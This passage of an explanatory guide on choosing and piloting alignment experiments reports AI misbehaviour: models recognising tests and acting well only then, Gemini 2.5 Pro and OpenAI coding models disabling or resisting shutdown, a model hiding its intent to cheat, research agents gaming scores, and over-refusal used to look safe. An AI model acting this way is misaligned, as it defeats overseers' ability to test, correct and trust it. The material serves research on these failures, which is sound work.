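4. **Check for switching too often.** If each new project takes two days to set up, someone who switches every week spends 40% of their time on set-up, while someone who switches every three weeks spends 13%. Before the budget runs out, switch only if something has ruled the project out or the new idea is clearly better after allowing for set-up.

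The MATS fellow might budget eight working days for the probe. The fellow would add ten more if the probe could tell realistic test questions from ordinary use with an AUC of at least 0.75 on a dataset it had not trained on. Otherwise the fellow would move to the training-data project and leave a note explaining why the probe failed and what would justify another try, such as a better set of realistic test questions.

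## When a quick experiment misleads

The fellow will decide whether to keep the probe based only on its score on realistic test questions. That score is a proxy for the real goal, which is to detect when far more capable models recognise that they are being tested. A probe that scores well today may not help with that. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, believes most of the field has gone wrong in this way.

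### The streetlight argument

*The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) begins with the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park but searches under a streetlight because the light is there. Wentworth thinks most alignment researchers similarly work on easy problems rather than the ones that could decide whether humanity survives.

Wentworth mainly blames selection. In his example, two new researchers, Alice and Bob, each get a few months of funding. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when nobody can check the answer. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to AI governance. Bob works on debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. He gets some small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks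 Bob has made no progress on any problem that matters. Few people would notice, because Bob's results are easy to see but their effect on humanity's survival is very hard to measure.

Suppose 50 researchers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones. After a few months, 10% of the first group and 70% of the second have results to show, and only those people continue. That leaves 5 people on hard problems and 35 on easy ones, so one in eight is working on a hard problem. After a second round with the same odds, one in fifty is. These proportions would be the same whether the hard problems were worth a hundred times as much as the easy ones or nothing.

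A stopping rule based on early results would also have Alice stop and Bob continue. That is reasonable for each of them, but if everyone in a field follows the rule, the field will abandon its hardest problems. Funders can partly correct this by treating Alice's explanation of why the problem is hard as a result worth funding.

Newcomers turn to easy problems even before anyone has judged their work, which selection can't explain. Wentworth's third character, Carol, notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, which would hide problems and spoil the feedback needed to fix them. She briefly wonders whether a solution could work without accurate sensors, but she sees nowhere to start and goes back to something easier. She justifies this afterwards, perhaps by saying that the easier version is still useful or that future AIs will solve the harder one. Wentworth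 wants the field to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, because in his experience they more often see where to start on hard problems.

A quick experiment can mislead when the method being tested is training a model on human ratings of its answers. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* points out that this method works fairly well for current models but should fail for superhuman ones, because people won't be able to judge those models' work reliably. A pilot on a current model would make the method look good and provide no evidence about the later failure.

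Wentworth assumes in the post that the popular problems are the wrong ones and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. He concedes that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. But his selection model does show that a steady supply of results is weak evidence that a line of work matters.

### What easier problems can teach

Bob's work may be more useful than Wentworth allows. Debate is meant to help people supervise AI on questions they can't judge alone, and researchers can test whether it does. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith suggests choosing a question with a known answer, having one AI argue for the true answer and another for a false one, and seeing whether a judge who doesn't know the answer at first reaches the truth. Carlsmith lists early work on debate and latent knowledge as research that people could only evaluate by thinking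 about it. Now that models have improved, researchers can test some ideas of this kind.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind makes a more general version of this reply in the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. He thinks the vast majority of the world's progress comes from incremental work, and that such work can substantially reduce the risk from AI even if nobody ever "solves" alignment. Richard Ngo agrees that incremental engineering could reduce the risk, but calls this getting lucky. He wants more research that would let people know in advance that a method will work.

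Abstract arguments have a feedback problem too. Carlsmith notes that disagreements in philosophy, politics and forecasts of the distant future tend to persist because people can only think and argue, and never see the answer in time. Someone like Alice could spend years on a difficulty that future systems turn out not to have. *How hard a problem is alignment?* (2026) argues that some earlier concerns about AI don't apply to language models, which few people had in mind when they raised those concerns.

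Some experiments are impossible to run safely, such as giving a superintelligence a real chance to take over the world and seeing whether it does. Carlsmith argues that people often predict behaviour they haven't tested. He can be confident that his acquaintance Bob wouldn't stab him with a butcher's knife, even if he has never handed Bob one to find out. But that confidence depends on Bob behaving the same way when nobody is checking, and some AI models already behave differently when they recognise a test. Carlsmith regards this as a crucial problem, and expects that building a safe superintelligence will take much research that nobody can check by experiment.

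### Pragmatic interpretability

Google DeepMind's interpretability team kept experimenting but changed what it measured. For years it had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. In 2025 it moved to an approach it calls pragmatic interpretability, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes.

1. Choose a "North Star", a stepping stone towards advanced AI going well. One example is stopping models from acting differently when tested.
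2. Choose a proxy task that researchers can attempt now, such as finding a current model that behaves differently when tested and suppressing that behaviour.
3. Ask whether success on the task would really make you believe that you had made progress towards the North Star. If it wouldn't, find another task.
4. Try the simplest methods first, and develop new ones only when those fail.

By the end of 2025, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers were doing this kind of work.

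Google DeepMind's team gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its favourite example. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on the model, the rate of bad behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers partly suppressed that recognition by adjusting the model's internal activity, the rate rose to about 8%. The adjustment itself might have made the model behave worse, though the team doubts it did.

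The team's main example of a bad measure comes from its work on sparse autoencoders. For months it tried to improve how accurately the method could reconstruct a model's activity from a few components. Nobody could say how small the error had to be, or what reducing it would make possible. The team learned more by testing the method on specific tasks. Neel Nanda explains in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected explanations of what a model was doing, but simpler methods were better at detecting or changing a concept that researchers already had in mind.

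In a third case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script while working through a set of maths problems, even when told to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that the model was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. Once the prompt made clear that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Another group found that some OpenAI coding models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification, so confusion may not explain every case.

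The Sonnet case doesn't entirely support the Google DeepMind team's method. The Anthropic researchers began by wondering what would happen if they made the model think it was in real use, and they had no proxy task. Jack Lindsey, who leads the Anthropic group, finds proxy tasks useful as a final check but is wary of focusing on them during the research. The Google DeepMind team replies that his group has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where there is more to discover by chance. It advises most other researchers to set a time limit on exploration and look for a proxy task at the end.

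### Objections to the pragmatic approach

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the older ambition of understanding how models work in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that if people understand why a method works, it is more likely to keep working on future models, or at least to show warning signs before it fails. He compares fixing a model without that understanding to changing settings in broken software until the fault goes away.

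Gao also denies that his approach lacks feedback. For example, researchers can look for the small circuit that produces a behaviour in a model, disable everything else, and check whether the behaviour remains. In 2022, the circuit researchers found for one simple behaviour contained more than 1,500 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though in models it trained specially to be easier to interpret. Every existing method still scores zero on the strictest measures. Gao and the pragmatists both want measurable progress, but they disagree about which measures would carry over to more powerful AI.

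*What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* asks what larger plan the pragmatic work serves. Completely understanding a model might one day let researchers guarantee that it is reporting its beliefs honestly, whereas a collection of useful tools may only strengthen existing plans. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) argues that researchers can't pursue both understanding and better scores, because the scores end up taking priority.

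*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes a compromise. Researchers would train an AI assistant to predict a model's behaviour from the model's internal activity, but force the assistant to pass its information through a short list of concepts that people can inspect. The prediction score would provide feedback, but it wouldn't show whether people had understood the concepts correctly, so researchers would need to test that separately.

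A reader of the Google DeepMind post disagrees with the team about where good proxies come from. One way to extract a model's secrets is to force its answer to begin with words such as "My secret plan is". The reader expects this to work less well as models learn to watch for it, and would rather test the method on a model that researchers have made aware of the trick. The team prefers problems that arise naturally in current models, when it can find a good one, because artificial models may have quirks that real ones lack.

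Even a well-chosen proxy can stop tracking the goal once people start optimising it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The team's example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and would miss real strategic deception. The team recommends regularly looking for ways a proxy could fail. In *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, Amer (2026) broadly supports the pragmatic approach but considers this recommendation inadequate, because researchers still have no method for telling when a proxy has stopped working.

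### Why alignment results are hard to grade

A reader can judge a string theory textbook by checking its claims, or by looking at who wrote it and how other physicists reviewed it. Carlsmith calls the first output-focused evaluation and the second process-focused evaluation. Most judgements mix the two. For example, a detective may believe a detailed alibi partly because the suspect seems incapable of inventing one. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence.

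How well people can judge an output depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith distinguishes three.

| Kind of research | How people judge a result | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | A score improves | Reducing how often a model cheats on its tasks |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Finding out why a model cheats |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Deciding which kinds of cheating would be dangerous in a far more capable model |

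Carlsmith cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025), who trained a model not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning. The model learned to hide its intention to cheat, but it kept cheating. A researcher who only counted the bad intentions expressed in the reasoning would have concluded that the training worked. Researchers needed a further experiment to show that the cheating continued, and they need argument to decide how much that matters for future systems.

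Evaluating the process can help when the output is hard to judge. Researchers can try a measure on cases where they know the answer, for example by giving a model a hidden goal and asking colleagues who don't know it to find it. They can also check whether results on easy problems have predicted results on harder ones. Suppose the better of two methods on small models was also better on medium-sized models in 16 of 20 past comparisons. That suggests small models identify the better method for medium-sized models 80% of the time, though with so few comparisons the true figure could be from about 58% to 92%. The rate might also not hold for very large models, since going from medium-sized to very large might be a bigger step.

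### How a weak proxy lowers the value of a pilot

A pilot can be cheap and accurate and still give little information, because it measures the proxy and not the goal. Return to the choice between project A, worth a certain 10, and project B, with a 20% chance of being worth 40. The pilot is still right 80% of the time, but now only about whether B will succeed on the proxy. If proxy and goal agree with probability v, the pilot is right about the goal with probability

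0.8v + 0.2(1 − v)

The second term covers cases where the pilot is wrong about the proxy and the proxy is wrong about the goal, so the two errors cancel out.

| How often proxy and goal agree | Pilot's accuracy about the goal | Value of the pilot | Value of a larger experiment that settles the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 3.2 | 6.0 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| 80% | 68% | 1.5 | 3.2 |
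| 70% | 62% | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| 60% | 56% | 0 | 0.4 |

A two-day pilot uses time worth about 0.3 units, so it is worth running only if the proxy and the goal agree at least two-thirds of the time. Making the pilot instant would add 0.3 units to its net value, while raising the agreement from 70% to 90% would add 1.7. A day spent choosing a better proxy can therefore be worth more than a faster experiment.

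These figures assume that the researcher knows how weak the proxy is and ignores a worthless result. If the proxy is unrelated to the goal but the researcher trusts it anyway, the average value of the chosen project falls from 10 to 9. A proxy can also point the wrong way. On Anthropic's original tests, a model could improve its score by getting better at recognising tests, so the score could rise as the evidence for its good behaviour grew weaker.

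### When analysis should come first

An expensive run is worth analysing first because a design mistake could waste all the money spent on it. Training the two models that the fellow's training-data project has to compare would cost about $70,000. If there is a 10% chance that a design flaw would make the results unusable, the expected waste is $7,000. A week of a fellow's stipend is $1,250, so a week spent looking for flaws pays for itself if it has at least an 18% chance of catching one that exists. The same week would be wasted on a $20 run that anyone can repeat the next day. Carlsmith warns that alignment experiments could become much more expensive if ordinary pretraining turns out to produce scheming models, since researchers would have to compare different ways of pretraining. Some experiments can't be repeated at all. For example, once researchers have used a hidden set of test questions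 to improve a method, they can no longer use those questions as an independent check.

A little analysis can often show in advance that an experiment wouldn't change anybody's plan and isn't worth running. Jessica Hullman's *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* applies this idea to studies of whether explanations of a model help people. Suppose auditors have to say whether a model's training data included toxic comments, and half the models were trained on such data. Auditors who guessed would be right 50% of the time. If an ideal reasoner with the same information could reach only 55%, no explanation of that information could help by more than five points. A study with 100 judgements has a margin of error of about ten points, so it would probably detect no benefit however good the explanation was. Hullman recommends calculating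 this ceiling first and choosing another task if it is too low. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) also estimates how much the explanation could add to what people already manage without it, since the ceiling may be high only because the task is easy.

An experiment may harm people other than the researcher, either directly or by speeding up dangerous capabilities. The usual estimate of a pilot's value leaves out this harm, and nobody can withdraw a capability once others have copied it. A pilot worth 3.2 units is not worth running if it has a 1% chance of doing more than 320 units of harm. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that most research that helps people direct AI probably also helps them make it more capable. Carlsmith is less worried, because companies already spend so much on capabilities that a safety researcher's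 contribution is probably small. His reply is convincing for a probe on a public model, but less so for a new training method that would also make models more useful. A researcher should discuss such a method with colleagues before testing it, and again before publishing.

Analysis should also come first when nobody has argued that the measure is linked to the goal. More data can't supply that argument, as the work on sparse autoencoders showed. The researcher can keep the argument short, but should include a way the score could improve without progress towards the goal. If that looks likely, the researcher should change the measure before collecting data.

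### A pre-run check

Before starting an experiment, a researcher can write down three things.

1. The claim that the experiment tests, including how the measure relates to the goal.
2. The result to expect if the claim is true, and the result to expect under the most plausible alternative.
3. The decision that would follow from each result.

If the second answer is the same for both hypotheses, or the third is the same for both results, the experiment needs a new design. For the fellow's probe, the obvious alternative is that it detects the style of test questions rather than the model's recognition of them. People often use language models to write test questions, which can give the questions a recognisable style.

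The crude pilot compares blatant test questions with ordinary ones, so it can't separate these explanations. A better pilot would use only test questions in the same style. It would compare answers where the model's written reasoning mentions a possible test with answers where it doesn't.

| | Crude pilot | Revised pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The probe separates test questions from ordinary ones | The probe detects when the model suspects a test |
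| Expected AUC if the probe detects recognition | About 0.95 | About 0.8 |
| Expected AUC if it detects style | About 0.95 | About 0.5 |
| Decision | Continue in either case | Continue at 0.7 or above, otherwise fix the probe or switch |

The expected score in the revised pilot is only 0.8 because the model may sometimes recognise a test without mentioning it. With about 100 answers of each kind, chance would rarely move the AUC by more than 0.1.

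Suppose the fellow starts out thinking the probe is equally likely to detect recognition or style. A score of 0.95 in the crude pilot would leave the probability of each at 50%. In the revised pilot, suppose the probe has an 80% chance of reaching 0.7 if it detects recognition and a 5% chance if it detects style. Reaching 0.7 would then raise the fellow's confidence in recognition to 94%, and falling short would lower it to 17%. The revised pilot may take an extra day, mostly to collect enough answers in which the model mentions a test.

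## Choosing what to study when AI agents run the experiments

An AI agent could do most of the extra work in that revised pilot overnight. An automated alignment researcher is a more autonomous agent that proposes, runs and interprets alignment experiments with little human direction. Testing an idea with such agents takes much less effort, so it is worth testing ideas that people would once have ruled out without an experiment. But people still have to decide what the agents should measure and whether to believe the results, and agents have not reduced the effort of either job as much.

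### Training a strong model from a weak one's labels

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents a problem that resembles supervising an AI more capable than its supervisors. A small, weak model labels training examples and makes many mistakes. The researcher has to train a larger, stronger model without seeing any correct labels. The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

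PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong student would reach 80% if it trained on correct labels. A student that reaches 70% scores 0.5.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and scored 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents scored 0.97 in five days. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

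The comparison overstates the agents' advantage. The two researchers only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so 0.97 is the best of many attempts on the same test questions. They also found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, none of which the researchers had predicted.

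New data give a fairer test of the methods. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the best method scored 0.94 on judging maths answers and 0.47 on judging code, which was still double the human result. The second-best method scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code.

Wen and colleagues then tried a single method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method had scored 0.78 on the original task, but here it improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they applied it poorly. They also think agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with, and other models and data may lack those features.

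### How the April agents chose what to try

Each agent started with a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or changing the weight of different training examples. A second team of nine agents without these directions soon settled on a few similar ideas, such as training the student on its own predictions. That team progressed more slowly and finished with a lower score, though still almost three times the human score.

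Wen and colleagues observed that more detailed planning made results worse. When they had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the ideas clustered in a few directions, and many that sounded principled did not work. Agents also did worse with a fixed workflow than with none. Agents that organised their own work ran small experiments to check an idea's main assumption, and ran full training only if the assumption held. Steinhardt recommends much the same approach to human researchers. The observations about agents come from development runs, so they are weaker evidence than the main results.

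The agents also succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. One method, which the researchers call "alien", scored each training example partly by whether the strong model's internal activity was similar for other examples with the same label. It then trained on the best-scoring half and reached a PGR of 0.75. If the researchers had ranked directions on paper and tested only their favourites, they would have missed some of these successes.

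### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a larger study of ten failures, including deception, leaking private information and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed training methods, tried each one on a small model for about half an hour, and used the scores to decide what to try next.

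For each failure, the agents had to improve scores on three to five benchmarks. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean of these shares. With two benchmarks, a method that closes 80% of one gap and 20% of the other scores 40%, while a method that closes all of one gap and none of the other scores 0%. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that copied from a stronger model or clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

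Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. Chen and colleagues ran three tests of whether the improvements carried over.

- On a benchmark that the agents had never seen, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures.
- The improvements held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.
- In audits where another AI tried to provoke the failure in conversation, the trained models did better in almost every comparison.

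The check on general abilities was fairly loose and could miss a drop of about 11 points. The models got worse at following instructions in all ten cases.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. About 60 hours of this training closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for Anthropic's full alignment training of the released model. This result is more encouraging than the April attempt at production scale, though the score came from the same kind of audit that the agent was trying to improve results on.

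### Agents compared with experienced researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea, and their ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. At the study's prices of $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a person, five agents cost $960 for 48 hours, not counting graphics processors, while one researcher costs $1,200 for eight hours.

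Much of the agents' advantage may come from being able to try again, since they learned from about 150 scored attempts per failure while the researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing any results. Taking the highest of 150 noisy scores also exaggerates how good the winner is. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the average human proposal closed 20%, but Anthropic reports that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

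Starting from human ideas did not help the agents either. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that began from a researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the results were similar. In a separate test on jailbreaks, they gave each agent in a team of five a different human idea. These teams at first used a wider mix of methods than teams that shared one idea, equivalent to 3.7 equally common types of method rather than 2.8. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and the teams with different ideas did no better than those that shared one. By the second half of the runs, every kind of team was using the equivalent of only 1.3 types.

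This weakens the April finding about diversity, which compared only one team with directions and one without, whereas the jailbreak test ran seven teams of each kind. However, the agents in the jailbreak test began by reading a shared survey of published methods, which may have given every team the same ideas, and one type of method may work best against jailbreaks. Giving agents different directions is still worth doing because it takes only a few minutes. A researcher should then check whether the agents are still working on different things a day later.

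Chen and colleagues also tried rejecting any proposal that a judge model found too predictable. The resulting methods scored at least as well as the usual ones. In audits, the new method did much better on power-seeking but worse on sycophancy.

### Whether cheap trials can replace judgement

In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike, one of the April study's authors, is optimistic about letting models try many things, even if someone with better taste would know that most were uninteresting. People could then filter the findings and have the models repeat the best ones. He adds that his colleagues spend only a very small fraction of their research time on decisions based on taste. Anthropic similarly suggests that a large volume of ideas might make up for a lack of taste. The researchers in TASTE barely agreed about which proposals were better, so little might be lost by abandoning that sort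 of ranking.

But an important decision can take little time. For example, a fellow may spend one day choosing a project and sixty days carrying it out.

Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, takes the other side. He divides alignment research into four kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Example | What Africa expected in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specified technical work | Running a standard set of tests on a new model | AI does nearly all of it within 6–12 months |
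| Open-ended technical work | Designing a new test for sycophancy | Steady progress, at different speeds in different fields |
| Formalisation | Defining deception precisely enough to test for it | AI roughly doubles what people can do, with no larger change within 18 months |
| Strategic judgement | Deciding what the field should work on | AI takes this over last |

Africa thinks the bottleneck in alignment research is now formalisation and strategic judgement rather than technical work. As experiments get cheaper, each decision about what to study directs more of them, so good judgement becomes more valuable. He would stop funding people mainly to implement experiments and invest heavily in people with good research taste.

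He admits that he has little evidence about formalisation. His evidence about strategic judgement is mainly that even optimists have not claimed AI can do it. He also thinks the situation could change suddenly, for example if someone finds a quick way to check claims about alignment, or if models turn out to be able to replace taste with search.

A test from August 2026 was meant to measure one part of research taste. Seven models saw the main finding of each of four alignment papers, but not the follow-up experiments, and were asked for up to 64 proposals at a time. Together, the models proposed all eight hidden experiments for one paper but only two of seven for another. The other five depended on connecting the finding to a separate training technique, which no model did. The strongest models did not clearly beat smaller ones.

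A reader noticed that the results listed one model as having memorised a paper published two months after the model's release. The designers conceded that their check for memorisation was unreliable. The reader did not think memorisation had affected the results, but worried that the samples were small and that the prompts might not have brought out the models' full ability. The reader also said that proposals are hard to grade when a paper could reasonably have gone in many directions. Models got no credit for good experiments missing from the paper, so a low score may only mean that the model chose a different direction.

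### Choosing what the agents should improve

The two sides are partly talking about different choices. Leike and Anthropic are mostly discussing which method to try once there is a score, while Africa is discussing what the score should be. In both Anthropic studies, people chose the problem and built the measure before the agents started.

In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) counts designing measures as conceptual research, even though experimenters usually do it. He argues that specifying what experiments should measure becomes more urgent when automation makes them easy to run. He also warns that optimising the best available measure of alignment could produce worse results than following a training process that people have good reasons to trust.

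In the August study, agents tried to improve only one benchmark for prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model, and closed 71% of the gap on it. Their method did much worse on two other benchmarks for the same failure, closing 2% of the gap on one and widening it by 12% on the other. The agents would not have found this out by spending more hours on the first benchmark, because the fault was in the choice of measure.

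In the second case, twelve agents spent a week reducing ten failures at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. The best submission that passed every check scored 22 out of 100. Another scored 48, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because it made the model refuse more harmless requests. They had added a check for this in advance because refusing more requests is the easiest way for a model to look safe. Without that check, the winning submission would have made the model less useful.

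Higher scores may also stop predicting better audit results well before the top of the ranking. For deception, a method from the middle of the ranking did about as well in audits as the winner. For prompt injection, the middle method achieved a 6.2-point improvement, compared with 6.6 for the winner. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two failures, so the pattern is only suggestive. If it holds, a researcher should stop the agents earlier and spend the remaining time on a better measure.

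People may not be good at this work either. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expect people to eventually act like a funding body, judging the agents' results and deciding which directions get resources. They list steering research among the tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed. Africa may therefore be right that judgement is becoming more important, even if nobody has shown that experienced researchers' judgement is good enough.

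### Checking takes over as the limit

Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking their agents' methods than they would have needed to come up with them. They had a single score and methods people could follow, but other teams have had more trouble.

*Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes runs at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, where four to six agents work for about 16 hours and produce about 200 submissions. Even at ten minutes each, reading them would take a person more than four working days. The agents' writing also becomes harder to understand as a run goes on. After one run, a researcher who knew the task well reported that all the agents had done valuable work, but questioning the agents partway through revealed that some had spent part of their time gaming the score.

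In another run, Arcadia Impact asked agents to gather evidence for a blog post. After about 150 submissions the post had barely changed, because the agents kept resubmitting it to try to get a higher score by chance. When the team repeated the run with a different model, the agents behaved the same way and found the same unusual piece of evidence. Repeating a run can show that a result is reproducible, but it is a poor way to catch a mistake the agents tend to make every time.

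Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' work to get harder to check. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people miss. Agents that share the same training may also make the same errors. Suppose ten experiments each have a 30% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If their errors are unrelated, all ten will clear it about six times in a million. Now suppose all ten rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and that they would all clear the model if it were false. Then all ten will clear the model at least 5% of the time. A safety assessment that treated the results as independent would underestimate this risk by a factor of thousands, even if it used an accurate error rate for each experiment.

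### What happens when a pilot falls from $5,000 to $200

Suppose the MATS fellow faces the earlier choice between projects A and B, and each unit is worth $1,500. A is then worth $15,000, and B has a 20% chance of being worth $60,000. The analysis is still right 60% of the time and the pilot 80%. The analysis now takes one day, at $250 a day, and checking the pilot's result takes the fellow half a day.

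| | Day of analysis | Pilot at $5,000 | Pilot at $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the information | $600 | $4,800 | $4,800 |
| Price of the experiment | $0 | $5,000 | $200 |
| Fellow's time | $250 | $125 | $125 |
| Net gain | $350 | −$325 | $4,475 |

If the pilot costs $5,000, the fellow should do the analysis. The pilot is the better choice below $4,325, and at $200 it is better by a wide margin. Making it free would add only another $200 to its advantage.

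Skipping the check to save time would be a mistake. If an unchecked result were right only 60% of the time, the $200 pilot would be worth $600, a net gain of $400. The half-day of checking therefore adds more than $4,000.

The fellow no longer needs a day of analysis to predict whether B will work, and could spend that day finding a better proxy for the pilot to measure.

The lower price also lets the fellow test more ideas. A computing budget of $12,000 pays for two pilots at $5,000 or 60 at $200. Checking 60 results would take 30 days, half of the fellowship, so the fellow still has to decide which ideas to leave out.

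Suppose the fellow has 60 ideas and five days for checking results, enough to check ten. If values follow a normal distribution and pilots rank 80% of pairs of ideas correctly, testing ten ideas at random and taking the best would gain 1.24 standard deviations over an average idea. If the fellow first read all 60 proposals for ten minutes each and tested the ten that looked best, the gain would rise to about 1.6, even if the reading ranked only 60% of pairs correctly. If a standard deviation is worth $7,500, the ten hours of reading add nearly $3,000 and take time worth about $310.

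The fellow could also run all 60 pilots and check only the ten with the highest scores. That would use the whole computing budget, and the top ten would probably include any result that an agent had inflated.

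## Recognising too much analysis and too little

A fellow with 60 ideas and a team of agents can still go wrong in two ways, both of which feel like hard work. The fellow can let the ten hours of reading stretch to three weeks, or start all 60 pilots on the first evening and understand none of them.

### How the two mistakes look

Analysis paralysis means continuing to compare options when it is no longer worth the time. Analysing too little has no common name, but colleagues can usually spot it.

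| | Too much analysis | Too little analysis |
|---|---|---|
| What the researcher feels | Every new consideration seems important, so deciding now seems careless | Something is always running, so the project seems to be moving |
| What a colleague sees | The planning document grows, but the preferred option stays the same | Results pile up, but nobody can say what they imply |
| What happens to experiments | One waits for weeks, then takes an afternoon | Long runs finish and nobody can interpret them, or the researcher switches projects before they finish |

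A preferred option that never changes is probably the clearest sign of too much analysis. If it hasn't changed in n days of analysis, the chance that another day will change it is roughly 1/(n + 2). This estimate comes from Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes that every rate of change was equally likely at the start. In the earlier choice between projects A and B, switching options after the desk analysis gained 0.9 units on average, and a day of a fellow's time was worth 0.17. After three days without a change, the expected gain from a fourth day is 0.18 units, slightly more than the fellow's time is worth. If the fourth day brings no change either, the expected gain from a fifth is 0.15, which is less than the time is worth.

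Postponed experiments are easier to notice. A commenter on a post about this subject had several times put off an experiment for days or weeks, then finished it in one to three hours and learned something very useful. The delay can waste much more time than the experiment takes. If an experiment has a 30% chance of overturning a plan, and the researcher works on the plan for three weeks before running the experiment, the expected waste is four and a half working days.

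A run that changes several things at once is often a sign of too little analysis. If a researcher alters the training data, the prompt and the learning rate together and the score rises, they can't tell which change helped. Frequent switching between projects is harder to judge, because dropping a project after a failed test is often right. It is a bad sign when the researcher can't say what they learned from the last project.

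### Chan's advice to touch reality

*Touch reality as soon as possible (when doing machine learning research)*, written by the alignment researcher Lawrence Chan around the end of 2022, describes both mistakes. Some newcomers read a few papers, form an ambitious hypothesis and spend months on a detailed plan, then find that its components work much less well than they expected. Others stop asking why anything happens and believe results that make no sense. They make small improvements by nearly blind search and end up doing whatever is popular.

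Chan's stereotype is that people from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites that host much of the discussion of alignment, avoid feedback, while academic and industry researchers avoid building models of what they see. He has made both mistakes. He wrote mainly about avoiding feedback, which he thought was far more common among his readers.

He uses "touching reality" to mean getting concrete feedback on whether a belief is right. Writing code doesn't count until an experiment gives a result. Theorists can get this feedback too, but inventing a formalism doesn't count until they can use it to prove new, nontrivial theorems.

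The newcomers Chan had in mind were often trying to combine several recent ideas into one project. Suppose a plan uses five published techniques, and each has a 70% chance of working as described in the new setting. If their failures are unrelated, all five will work only 17% of the time. Chan attributes such failures to misleading abstracts, results that depend on quirks of the original set-up, and code details that papers leave out. He recommends reproducing each technique separately before building on it and, like Steinhardt, testing the most likely points of failure early.

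Chan's own delays show why people put off quick tests of their ideas. He once spent a month on a type of neural network that treats sentences as trees, mostly cleaning up the code. A small artificial task would have exposed the problem sooner, but he was reluctant to doubt the only machine-learning idea he had.

On another project, he and his colleagues wanted an AI to learn what people value by choosing which questions to ask them. They spent several months trying to use Bayesian neural networks, which estimate their own uncertainty, because impressive papers by well-known professors had made the method look reliable. A few months later, an engineer at the same lab found that many such algorithms, including theirs, often failed on simple four-dimensional problems.

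He put off a third project for a month and a half because he dreaded the fiddly work. When a conference rejected one of his papers for lacking a simple study with human participants, he dropped the paper rather than run the study, though he adds that he was gloomy during the pandemic. After doing more of this work, he realised he had overestimated how tedious it would be.

Scott Emmons warned in a comment that toy examples can also mislead. In deep learning, an improvement on a toy problem often disappears on a real one, so he would spend almost no time on toy problems when the idea is mainly empirical. He prefers simple but realistic experiments, such as prompting an existing language model instead of fine-tuning one. The two views are compatible if researchers use toy problems mainly to reject ideas. Failure on a four-dimensional problem would have been a useful warning to Chan, even though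 success would have been little evidence about the real task.

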